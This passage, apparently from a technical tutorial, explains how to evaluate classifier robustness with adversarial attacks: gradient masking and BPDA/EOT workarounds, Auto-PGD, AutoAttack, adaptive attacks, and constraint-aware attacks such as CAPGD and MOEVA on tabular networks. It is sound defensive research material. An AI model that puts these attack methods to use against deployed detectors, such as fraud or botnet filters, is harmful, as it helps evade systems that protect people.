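| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| Normalised | 0.137 (red), 0.140 (green), 0.139 (blue) |

A tester who applies 0.0314 directly to normalised inputs lets each pixel change by only about 1.8 of the 255 steps. This is less than a quarter of the intended budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. Normalisation also shifts red values, with the usual mean of 0.485, to a range of about −2.12 to 2.25, so clipping them to between 0 and 1 would damage the image.

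Making normalisation the first layer of the attacked model avoids both errors. The attack then changes unnormalised pixels, with the same budget and valid range for every channel, and backpropagation accounts for the normalisation.

Preprocessing such as resizing, blurring or compression belongs inside the attacked model. It can weaken a perturbation, so an attack on the classifier alone may find changes that the complete system removes. Such an attack can also miss changes that exploit the preprocessing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) advises including preprocessing in the attack whenever possible.

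### Retesting saved images

Attacks usually work with continuous pixel values, but an 8-bit image file has only 256 levels per colour channel. Saving an adversarial example rounds each value to the nearest level, which changes it by up to half the gap between levels.

Rounding to 8-bit values when saving an image matters most for HopSkipJump, because its results lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the final binary search typically stops within about 0.00001 of the boundary. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, they move the image about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary, so the original label would return about half the time. Rounding also restores the original image completely if the largest change is below half an 8-bit step. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, Chen and colleagues report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.002 after 20,000 queries, which is about half a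 step.

Rounding can also push an image over the budget. Some papers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is 7.9 steps. A change of 7.9 steps rounds to 8, which exceeds the limit, so pixel values in an 8-bit image can change by at most 7 steps in either direction.

If the test is meant to cover real image files, the tester should save each adversarial image in a lossless format, reload it, and check its label and its distance from the original. For HopSkipJump, moving the image slightly further past the decision boundary before saving makes it more likely to still be adversarial when reloaded.

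### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as in networks that learn to resist FGSM but not PGD. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of a special case, which they call obfuscated gradients, where the design of a defence makes the gradients useless.

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to the pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
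- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each prediction. A gradient computed for one random choice may point in a poor direction for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in very deep computations, such as a defence that runs its input through a network many times. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.8, the result is about 0.0000000002 of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.2, the gradient grows about 80 million times.

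Limited numerical precision can also cause shattered gradients. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies this problem for cross-entropy. It builds on an earlier loss that uses the gap between the two largest logits to reduce rounding errors, and it treats this gap as a constant when computing the gradient.

### Attacking through the obstruction

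For each form of obfuscated gradient, Athalye and colleagues have a way to recover a useful search direction.

Against shattered gradients, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies a preprocessing function g and then a classifier f, and that g(x) is close to x. The attack computes the prediction f(g(x)) as usual. During backpropagation it pretends that g leaves its input unchanged, which gives

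∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, the attack runs the classifier on the rounded image but applies the classifier's gradient to the original pixels. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. If g is not close to the identity, the attacker can use any smooth approximation of g in the backward pass. The forward pass still has to use g itself, because replacing it there as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

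Against randomised defences, they use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several random draws. If t₁, …, t_k are random transformations of the input, the attacker follows

[∇ₓf(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓf(t_k(x))] / k.

The average estimates the direction that works best across the defence's random choices.

When a defence's repeated computation makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can rewrite the input as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function and the computation leaves h(z) unchanged. The attacker then searches over z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through every repetition.

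Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partially broke the seventh, a defence for MNIST, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031.

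### Checks for a failing attack

Several simple comparisons can show that an attack is not working properly. Most of those below come from Athalye and colleagues, but the check on the number of steps comes from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

- A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, and it updates the gradient along the way. If FGSM does better, PGD is probably stuck at a local peak or using poor settings.
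- Accuracy should reach zero at a very large budget. With ε = 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker may replace any image with any other. If some images still resist, the search is failing, because adversarial examples certainly exist.
- A larger budget should not make the attack less successful, because it allows every change that a smaller one does.
- More steps should eventually stop helping. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the measured robust accuracy is too high.
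- Attacks that see only labels or scores should not beat white-box attacks. A clear win for an attacker with less information suggests that the gradients are misleading.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget.

A failed check shows that the attack is weak but doesn't identify the cause, which could be gradient masking, a bug or a step size that is too small. Passing every check doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the gradients may be misleading in a way that none of the checks detects.

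The k-winners-take-all defence clearly fails the comparison with black-box attacks. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions jump and the gradients are of little use to an attacker. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's best white-box attack lowered this to 32.34%, but Square Attack, which uses only output scores, lowered it to 20.44%.

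A black-box attack that does only slightly better than the white-box attacks is less worrying. On one MNIST network, the best white-box attack left 94.88% accuracy and Square Attack left 93.97%. A formal certificate shows that the true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so the white-box attack missed only a few adversarial examples, and the network was robust on nearly all the digits it classified correctly.

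*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs such checks before its main attacks. Its experiments use ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, PGD with 100 steps, and a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. If this means a 15-point difference in accuracy, k-winners-take-all would pass with a white-box accuracy of 32.34% but fail with the 39.99% measured using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The result of an automatic check therefore also depends on the strength of the white-box attack.

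### HopSkipJump against defended networks

HopSkipJump never uses the model's gradients, so hiding them does not stop it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on three defended MNIST classifiers. The first used defensive distillation, which masks gradients. The second used region-based classification, which labels many random points around an input and returns the most common label. The third was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

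| Defence | Budget | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Defensive distillation | ℓ2, 3.0 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based classification | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | ℓ2, 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

On the distilled network, HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to 50,000 queries to match Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The masking hardly affected how many queries it needed.

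Region-based classification caused more difficulty because its labels are random near the decision boundary. This made the binary search unstable, so Chen and colleagues had to stop it earlier, at a threshold of 0.01. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump still performed about as well as white-box attacks that used BPDA. This test supports using HopSkipJump on mildly randomised models, but only after adjusting the search threshold.

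The adversarially trained network was much more robust, although HopSkipJump's success rate of 11.0% exceeded the basic iterative method's 7.4%. The basic iterative method, a white-box attack, may simply have been too weak, although a gap like this can also be a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack later broke about 10.2% of the correctly classified digits on what is probably the same public network. If Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, as in their other MNIST tests, the 11.0% has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the two results agree. The stronger attacks lowered the estimate of robustness by only a few percentage points.

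### What agreement and disagreement show

If HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples within ε that PGD missed, the first things to check are PGD's step size, loss and number of restarts. If a well-tuned PGD attack still does much worse, gradient masking is the likely explanation.

It is normal for PGD to succeed more often than HopSkipJump, because PGD uses more information and HopSkipJump may run out of queries or stop at a local minimum far from the original input. A PGD success rate of 60% and a HopSkipJump success rate of 40% give no reason to suspect a problem with the model's gradients.

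Agreement between attacks is stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. PGD and HopSkipJump search in very different ways, so similar results make an error in either one less likely. But both may fail on a model that randomises its predictions, even when an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) would break it. PGD may follow a gradient that fits only one random draw, while noisy labels cause errors in HopSkipJump's binary search.

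HopSkipJump cannot certify a defence, however many queries it uses. The distances it reports are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. Its queries also cover very little of the permitted region. For example, 50,000 queries can check only a tiny fraction of the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners of an ℓ∞ ball around an MNIST image.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that testers would not have to choose a step size. The tester sets the number of steps, and the attack adjusts everything else. It begins with large steps of 2ε to explore the ε-ball, then shortens them as progress slows. Each move also includes momentum, with a weight of 0.75 on the new step and 0.25 on the previous move.

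The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

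The second condition helps the attack escape cycles. After halving the step, Auto-PGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. A longer run has later checkpoints, so it spends more steps exploring before refining its result.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It did worse mostly on defences with masked gradients.

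### The AutoAttack ensemble

Auto-PGD still depends on gradients and a loss, so Croce and Hein combined two versions of it with two other attacks. The original AutoAttack ensemble contains:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, run for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also run for 100 steps towards each of nine classes
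- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses scores but no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers cannot choose weak attack settings when testing their own defence. ART's version of AutoAttack differs from this ensemble.

The targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 means all the wrong classes. For a target class t, the loss is

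−(z_y − z_t) / [z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2],

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. It therefore requires at least four classes. Trying each target separately can find errors that an untargeted search misses. On one CIFAR-10 defence, untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left 48.41% accuracy, and the targeted version left 35.93%.

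No attack in the ensemble was reliable on every model. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss came closest, never falling more than 12 points behind the best attack. At their worst, FAB was 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy 89. Combining the attacks also helped when their results were similar, because they often succeeded on different images. On one defence, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10%, and the ensemble reduced it to 26.93%.

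The documentation by Croce and colleagues shows how successive attacks lower the estimate of robustness. They tested a robust CIFAR-10 network on 50 images, of which it classified 46 correctly. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct, or 58%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 27, and adding the DLR loss left 26, or 52%. On the full test set, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53%. The estimate from 50 images was more than seven points lower, which is about the error one would expect from chance in a sample that small. A run of this size is useful for checking code but too small for measuring robustness.

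AutoAttack remains a common test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 validation images per model, which gives a sampling error of up to about 1.6 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD can differ by much more than this sampling error. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with its variant of FGSM kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

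The standard ensemble needs changes for randomised models. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step. They also removed FAB, because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo them. With these changes, the accuracy of one defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a particular defence works. For example, if a system combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, an ordinary PGD attack might fool the classifier but be caught by the detector every time. An adaptive attack would search for an image that fools both.

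By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But an adaptive evaluation can still be inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Many papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their results do not give a failure rate for defences in general.

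Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They read each paper and its code, guessed which component was blocking the search, and designed a loss that ordinary gradient descent could optimise. A good loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. With an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even if it finds the highest possible value.

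A useful alternative for testing defences that detect adversarial examples is to choose a real image from another class and change the input until both produce similar values in one of the network's inner layers. The rest of the system then processes the altered input much as it would an ordinary member of the other class. If a loss is difficult to differentiate, an attack that uses only scores or labels may optimise it better than one that uses gradients, so HopSkipJump and similar methods are useful in white-box testing too.

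Adaptive attacks also matter during training. Some papers combined a new defence with adversarial training and claimed the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the new component had weakened the attack used in training and the network learned from poor adversarial examples.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests how far language models can design such attacks. For each published defence, a model must produce 1,000 altered images within a given perturbation budget. The most effective approach was to have the model write code for a standard attack such as PGD, test the result and then improve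 the code. The benchmark reports the average robust accuracy across defences and the number of defences whose accuracy under attack falls below half its clean value.

### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed ensemble

RobustBench ranks models by the best known estimate of their robust accuracy, which comes from AutoAttack unless someone has found a stronger attack. It generally accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because a standard test is more reliable on such models. These rules exclude the most obvious causes of shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients.

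As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it fails under attack on about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The model, from a paper presented in 2024, is a large WideResNet-94-16 network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Croce and Hein's 2020 study was 59.53%.

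The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, shows how a fixed ensemble of attacks such as AutoAttack can miss a weakness. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations of its internal features around their mean. This can leave an attack with no useful gradient where the variations are removed. Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on both CIFAR datasets, and RobustBench lists a similar difference for CIFAR-100.

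| Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to improve the two networks' robustness by 1.6 and 2.1 points. An adaptive attack using BPDA lowered accuracy by only two or three points more, but this left both networks slightly less robust than the originals. AutoAttack already included Auto-PGD, so the difference came from BPDA's better gradient for the MeanSparse operation. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

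A leaderboard's robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much clean accuracy was lost in making a model robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones have 4.8 to 7.8 points lower clean accuracy. Its robust accuracies are harder to accept, because it reports values up to 54% for CIFAR-100 at 8/255, while the top model on RobustBench has 42.67%.

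Results also depend on the code that runs the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises AttackBench's comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD consistently came close to the best result found by any attack at each budget. But the same attack could perform very differently in different libraries, so a weak implementation of a strong attack can make a model look robust. A published result should therefore name the attack, its settings, the library and its version.

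## Testing neural networks on tabular data

FGSM and PGD run on a neural network for tabular data just as they do on an image network, because both networks have gradients. The difficulty is interpreting the rows they return, since an attack may produce a row that could not exist, such as a loan applicant with 2.3 children. An unrelated problem is that some models used on tabular data, such as decision trees, have no gradients, so FGSM and PGD cannot run on them. People often use "tabular" to cover both problems, but only the first applies to neural networks.

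### One row at ε = 0.1

Suppose a bank scales every column of its loan table to between 0 and 1. Income originally runs from 0 to 200,000 and age from 17 to 90, so an applicant who earns 60,000 and is 40 years old has an income value of 0.3 and an age value of about 0.315. The table also stores each applicant's job type, one of three, as a one-hot code, with one column per type and a 1 in the column that applies. This applicant has the first job type, so the code is (1, 0, 0).

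With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM might raise the income to 0.4, raise the age to 0.415 and change the job code to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). In the original units, the applicant's income rises by 20,000 to 80,000 and their age by 7.3 years to 47.3, and anyone who reads the form could notice either change. The change that ε allows also depends on extreme values in the data. If one customer earning 2,000,000 had widened the income range, ε = 0.1 would allow a change of 200,000.

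The code (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) does not describe any job, and software that decodes it by taking the largest entry gets back the original job, (1, 0, 0). Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the first entry cannot fall below 1 − ε and the others cannot rise above ε, so decoding always returns the original job when ε is below 0.5. The code for the second job, (0, 1, 0), is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of √2 (about 1.41) from the original.

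A test at ε = 0.1 can therefore underestimate or overestimate the network's robustness. The network may change its prediction only because of a fractional job code that it would never receive in use, which makes it look less robust than it is. But the attack never produces a real change of job, so the test may miss changes that would alter the prediction. Decoding each row and resubmitting it corrects only the underestimate.

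### Rules that a valid row must obey

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, define a language for writing down feature constraints. Together with the list of columns an attacker can change, it covers four kinds of rule:

- Immutable features, which the attacker cannot change, such as an applicant's past repayments
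- Boundaries, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes in network traffic
- Types, such as whole numbers or a fixed set of categories
- Relations between features, such as a hostname that cannot be longer than the web address containing it.

Whole-number features cause the same problem as job codes. If the number of dependants runs from 0 to 5, ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.5, which is too small to add or remove a dependant. For a count that runs from 0 to 50, the same ε allows a change of up to 5.

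Relations are harder to satisfy because they involve several columns at once. In LCLD, a credit dataset based on Lending Club loans, the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% per month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack raises the loan to 11,000, the instalment has to rise to 365.36. FGSM moves each column according to the sign of its own gradient, so it would keep the instalment consistent with the loan only by chance.

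Some valid changes are also harder to make than others. A phisher can easily lengthen a web address but has to wait a year to make the domain a year older. A norm on scaled columns does not account for this difference.

Only some points in the ε-ball are valid rows, so true robust accuracy against valid changes is at least as high as true robust accuracy against all changes in the ball. Accuracy under ordinary PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy over the whole ball, so it can be higher or lower than true robust accuracy against valid changes.

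### Valid rows can still be implausible

A row can obey every rule and still be very unusual. Suppose income and monthly spending are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Starting from an average customer, one attack raises both by 1, and another raises income by 1 but lowers spending by 1. Both changes have an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.41, but the first produces an ordinary customer and the second a very unusual one.

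The Mahalanobis distance measures this difference by taking correlations into account. For two such features with changes a and b and correlation ρ, it is

√((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)).

This gives about 1.0 for the first customer and 6.3 for the second. Plausibility matters more if a fraud team or an automatic filter looks for unusual rows.

### Restricting or repairing the changes

The simplest remedy is to give each column i its own budget εᵢ. FGSM then adds εᵢ · sign(gᵢ) to each column, and PGD clips each column to within εᵢ of its original value. A bank might allow changes of up to 5,000 in income (0.025 on the scale above) and none in age. Budgets tighter than a real attacker's limits overstate robustness, while large ones can understate it because the attack still changes columns independently and can break the relations between them.

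A mask sets the perturbation budget to zero for selected columns, which suits immutable features. But a tester who masks every categorical column because the attack handles them badly will overstate robustness if real attackers can change those categories.

Repairing an invalid row after the attack means replacing it with a nearby valid one. Rounding and decoding are simple repairs, while restoring relations between features may require a constraint solver. The repaired row has to be run through the model again, because the repair may have undone the attack. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tested this kind of repair on two neural networks, one trained on LCLD and one on CTU-13, a dataset of ordinary and botnet traffic with 360 such relations. CPGD and MOEVA, explained below, instead account for the constraints during the search.

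| Attack | LCLD: misclassified | LCLD: misclassified and valid | CTU-13: misclassified | CTU-13: misclassified and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, then a solver | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CPGD | 22.03% | 9.85% | 17.57% | 0.00% |
| MOEVA | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

PGD fooled the botnet detector on every row, but none of the altered rows were valid. After the solver made them all valid, the detector classified every one correctly. MOEVA still found a valid adversarial example for every row, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the PGD and solver results that the detector was completely robust to valid changes.

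Repair can work better when the attack is designed for it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes CaFA, which runs a version of PGD adapted to tables and then projects the result onto constraints mined from the data. The researchers could not use CaFA in their own tests because their datasets had too many constraints.

### Constraint penalties and CAPGD

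An attack can also try to satisfy the constraints while it searches. Constrained PGD, or CPGD, turns each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it and grows as the row moves further from obeying it. For a rule a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. A hostname of 30 characters in a web address of 25 characters therefore has a penalty of 5. For a fixed set of values, the penalty is the distance to the nearest one. The attack then maximises

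L(θ, x′, y) − (the sum of all penalties).

The gradients of the loss and the penalties may move the row in different directions. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the difficulty on CTU-13 to its 360 relations, whose gradients can differ in direction or even oppose each other. If an attack gets stuck because of these conflicts, the test overstates the model's robustness.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, improved CPGD by borrowing from Auto-PGD. Their attack, CAPGD, works as follows.

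1. Start from the original row, and run the attack again from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss minus the penalties.
3. Take a step, beginning with a step size of 2ε, and project the result onto the ε-ball. Then add momentum and project again.
4. Repair the row by recalculating every feature that an equation defines, such as the instalment.
5. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled, using the same two conditions as Auto-PGD.
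6. After the last step, return the row with the highest value of the objective.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier paper on these methods, notes that CPGD could discard a good row because it returned only the last one. The repair in step 4 comes after the projection, so it can push a row slightly outside the budget. In the 2021 formula for CPGD, the projection comes after the repair and can break a constraint that the repair had just restored. A tester therefore has to check the label, the distance and the constraints on the final row.

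### MOEVA: searching without gradients

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate rows over many generations. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients. It searches for candidates that minimise the score of the original class, the distance from the original row and the sum of the penalties.

1. Fill the population with copies of the original row. These already satisfy every constraint, and in preliminary experiments they worked better than random rows.
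2. Combine pairs of candidates by exchanging blocks of columns.
3. Randomly alter some features of the new candidates, leaving immutable features alone and staying within the boundaries.
4. Calculate the three numbers for every candidate.
5. Keep the candidates that no other candidate dominates, fill any remaining places with a varied selection of the next best, and return to step 2.

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on score, distance and penalty, and better on at least one of them. For example, a row with a score of 0.6, a distance of 0.2 and no penalty dominates a row with a score of 0.7, a distance of 0.3 and no penalty. It does not dominate a row with a score of 0.4, a distance of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1, because that row is closer to fooling the model. MOEVA keeps both valid and invalid rows, so it can pass through invalid rows on the way to a valid adversarial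 example. A candidate counts as a success only if the model misclassifies it, it is within the budget and its penalty is zero.

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues combined the two attacks into the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the rows CAPGD failed to break. They tested five neural network designs on four datasets, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy for some of them. URL is a phishing dataset, and WiDS covers the survival of intensive-care patients.

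| Dataset and network | Clean | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

CAPGD was far stronger than CPGD, which left TabTransformer with 91.9% accuracy on the URL dataset. CAPGD ran in seconds, while MOEVA took about one to three minutes. But on CTU, CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples for any of the five networks. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid row as correctly classified, so TabNet's 96.1% accuracy under CAPGD means that the search failed. MOEVA reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

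MOEVA can also stop too early. After the default 100 generations, another CTU network, RLN, still had 94.0% accuracy. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. Two other CTU networks resisted the attack even with 1,000 generations.

These accuracies cover only one class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, because those are the rows an attacker would want to disguise. A network that labelled every address as phishing would score 100% before and after any attack. After adversarial training, TabNet had 99.5% clean accuracy on the phishing class but 0.0% on rejected loans, which suggests that training can push a network towards predicting one class. Such tests should also report accuracy on the other class.

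### Why HopSkipJump does not solve the problem

Although HopSkipJump needs no gradients, it searches the same continuous space as PGD, so it can produce invalid table rows. Its random probes add a small amount to every column, including immutable features and one-hot codes. Its binary search interpolates between two rows, and a point halfway between two jobs has the one-hot code (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Mixing two valid rows preserves linear rules, such as the limit on hostname length, but can break nonlinear ones. For example, the loan of 10,000 over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14, and a loan of 20,000 over 60 months at the same rate has an instalment of 444.89. The point halfway between them is a loan of 15,000 over 48 months with an instalment of 388.52, but the correct instalment for that loan is 395.01.

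Decoding each query before it reaches the model makes the types valid but can stop the search. With 105 columns and a current distance of 1, each probe is 1/105 long and typically moves a column by about 0.0009, or 0.07 years on the age scale above. After rounding, most probes become the same row and return the same label, so they give no information about direction. Label-only attacks built for tables change whole values instead.

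### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025) tested five white-box attacks on 11 datasets, three with categorical features and eight with only numerical ones. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary. The models were logistic regression, a standard neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The benchmark scales numerical features to between 0 and 1, one-hot encodes categorical ones and tests perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1.

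Like AttackBench, it counts a row as a success even if the model misclassified that row before the attack. For example, logistic regression has 63.7% clean accuracy on the Higgs dataset, so the success rate is about 36% without any attack.

The three ℓ∞ attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) were the most consistently successful. On Higgs, their success rates levelled off at a budget of about 0.07, while on Adult, a census dataset, this took a budget of 0.3 to 1. FGSM often did as well as PGD, which is expected for two-class logistic regression because FGSM is already optimal there. For the neural networks, PGD's ten steps of only ε/10 each may also have limited its success.

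On FT-Transformer, BIM became less successful as the perturbation budget grew, and on one dataset its success rate fell from 100% to about 40%. He et al. fixed this by cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20, so the drop was due to the attack's settings rather than the larger budget.

The benchmark also has four measures of imperceptibility. Proximity is the ℓ2 distance, and sparsity is the number of features changed. Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, so it penalises changes to features that vary little. Deviation is the share of rows that are outliers by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives this outlier rate for the datasets with categories.

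| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Near 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |

He et al. conclude that DeepFool best balances success and imperceptibility. Carlini and Wagner's attack made smaller changes, but it often failed, and any row it left unchanged counted as perfectly imperceptible.

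Some of the differences between attacks probably come from unequal budgets. The benchmark gives 0.3 as the common budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD in these comparisons. At that budget, a change to the 105 columns of Adult can be no longer than 0.3 × √105, or about 3.07, yet the reported average for PGD on the MLP is 4.42. The appendix lists a budget of 1 for this case, which would explain the figure. On a breast cancer dataset, PGD moved rows six times as far as BIM, but the appendix lists budgets of 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM.

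On the neural networks, PGD changed about half of the category columns, while the other attacks changed almost none. He et al. suggest that projection helps PGD handle discrete features. The random start is a simpler explanation. It moves each column up or down with equal probability, and clipping to the valid range cancels every downward move from 0 and every upward move from 1. About half of the columns therefore change even if their gradients are zero. Most of PGD's changes to categories may be noise. None of the four measures shows whether the resulting row is valid.

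### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained in advance on many synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows, called the context, it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. An attacker can compute its gradients as with any other neural network, and so can run white-box attacks on it.

Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attacks changed only the rows to classify, not the context.

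| Dataset | TabPFNv2, clean | CAPGD | CAA | TabICL, clean | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| URL | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| WiDS | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

Both models were much less robust than STG, the most robust ordinary network, which kept 52.6%, 56.9% and 63.6% accuracy under CAA, the combined attack. On URL, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 20.2% under CAA, so the gradient attack alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. Even CAA had not converged on URL, since increasing MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200 cut both models' accuracy there by more than half.

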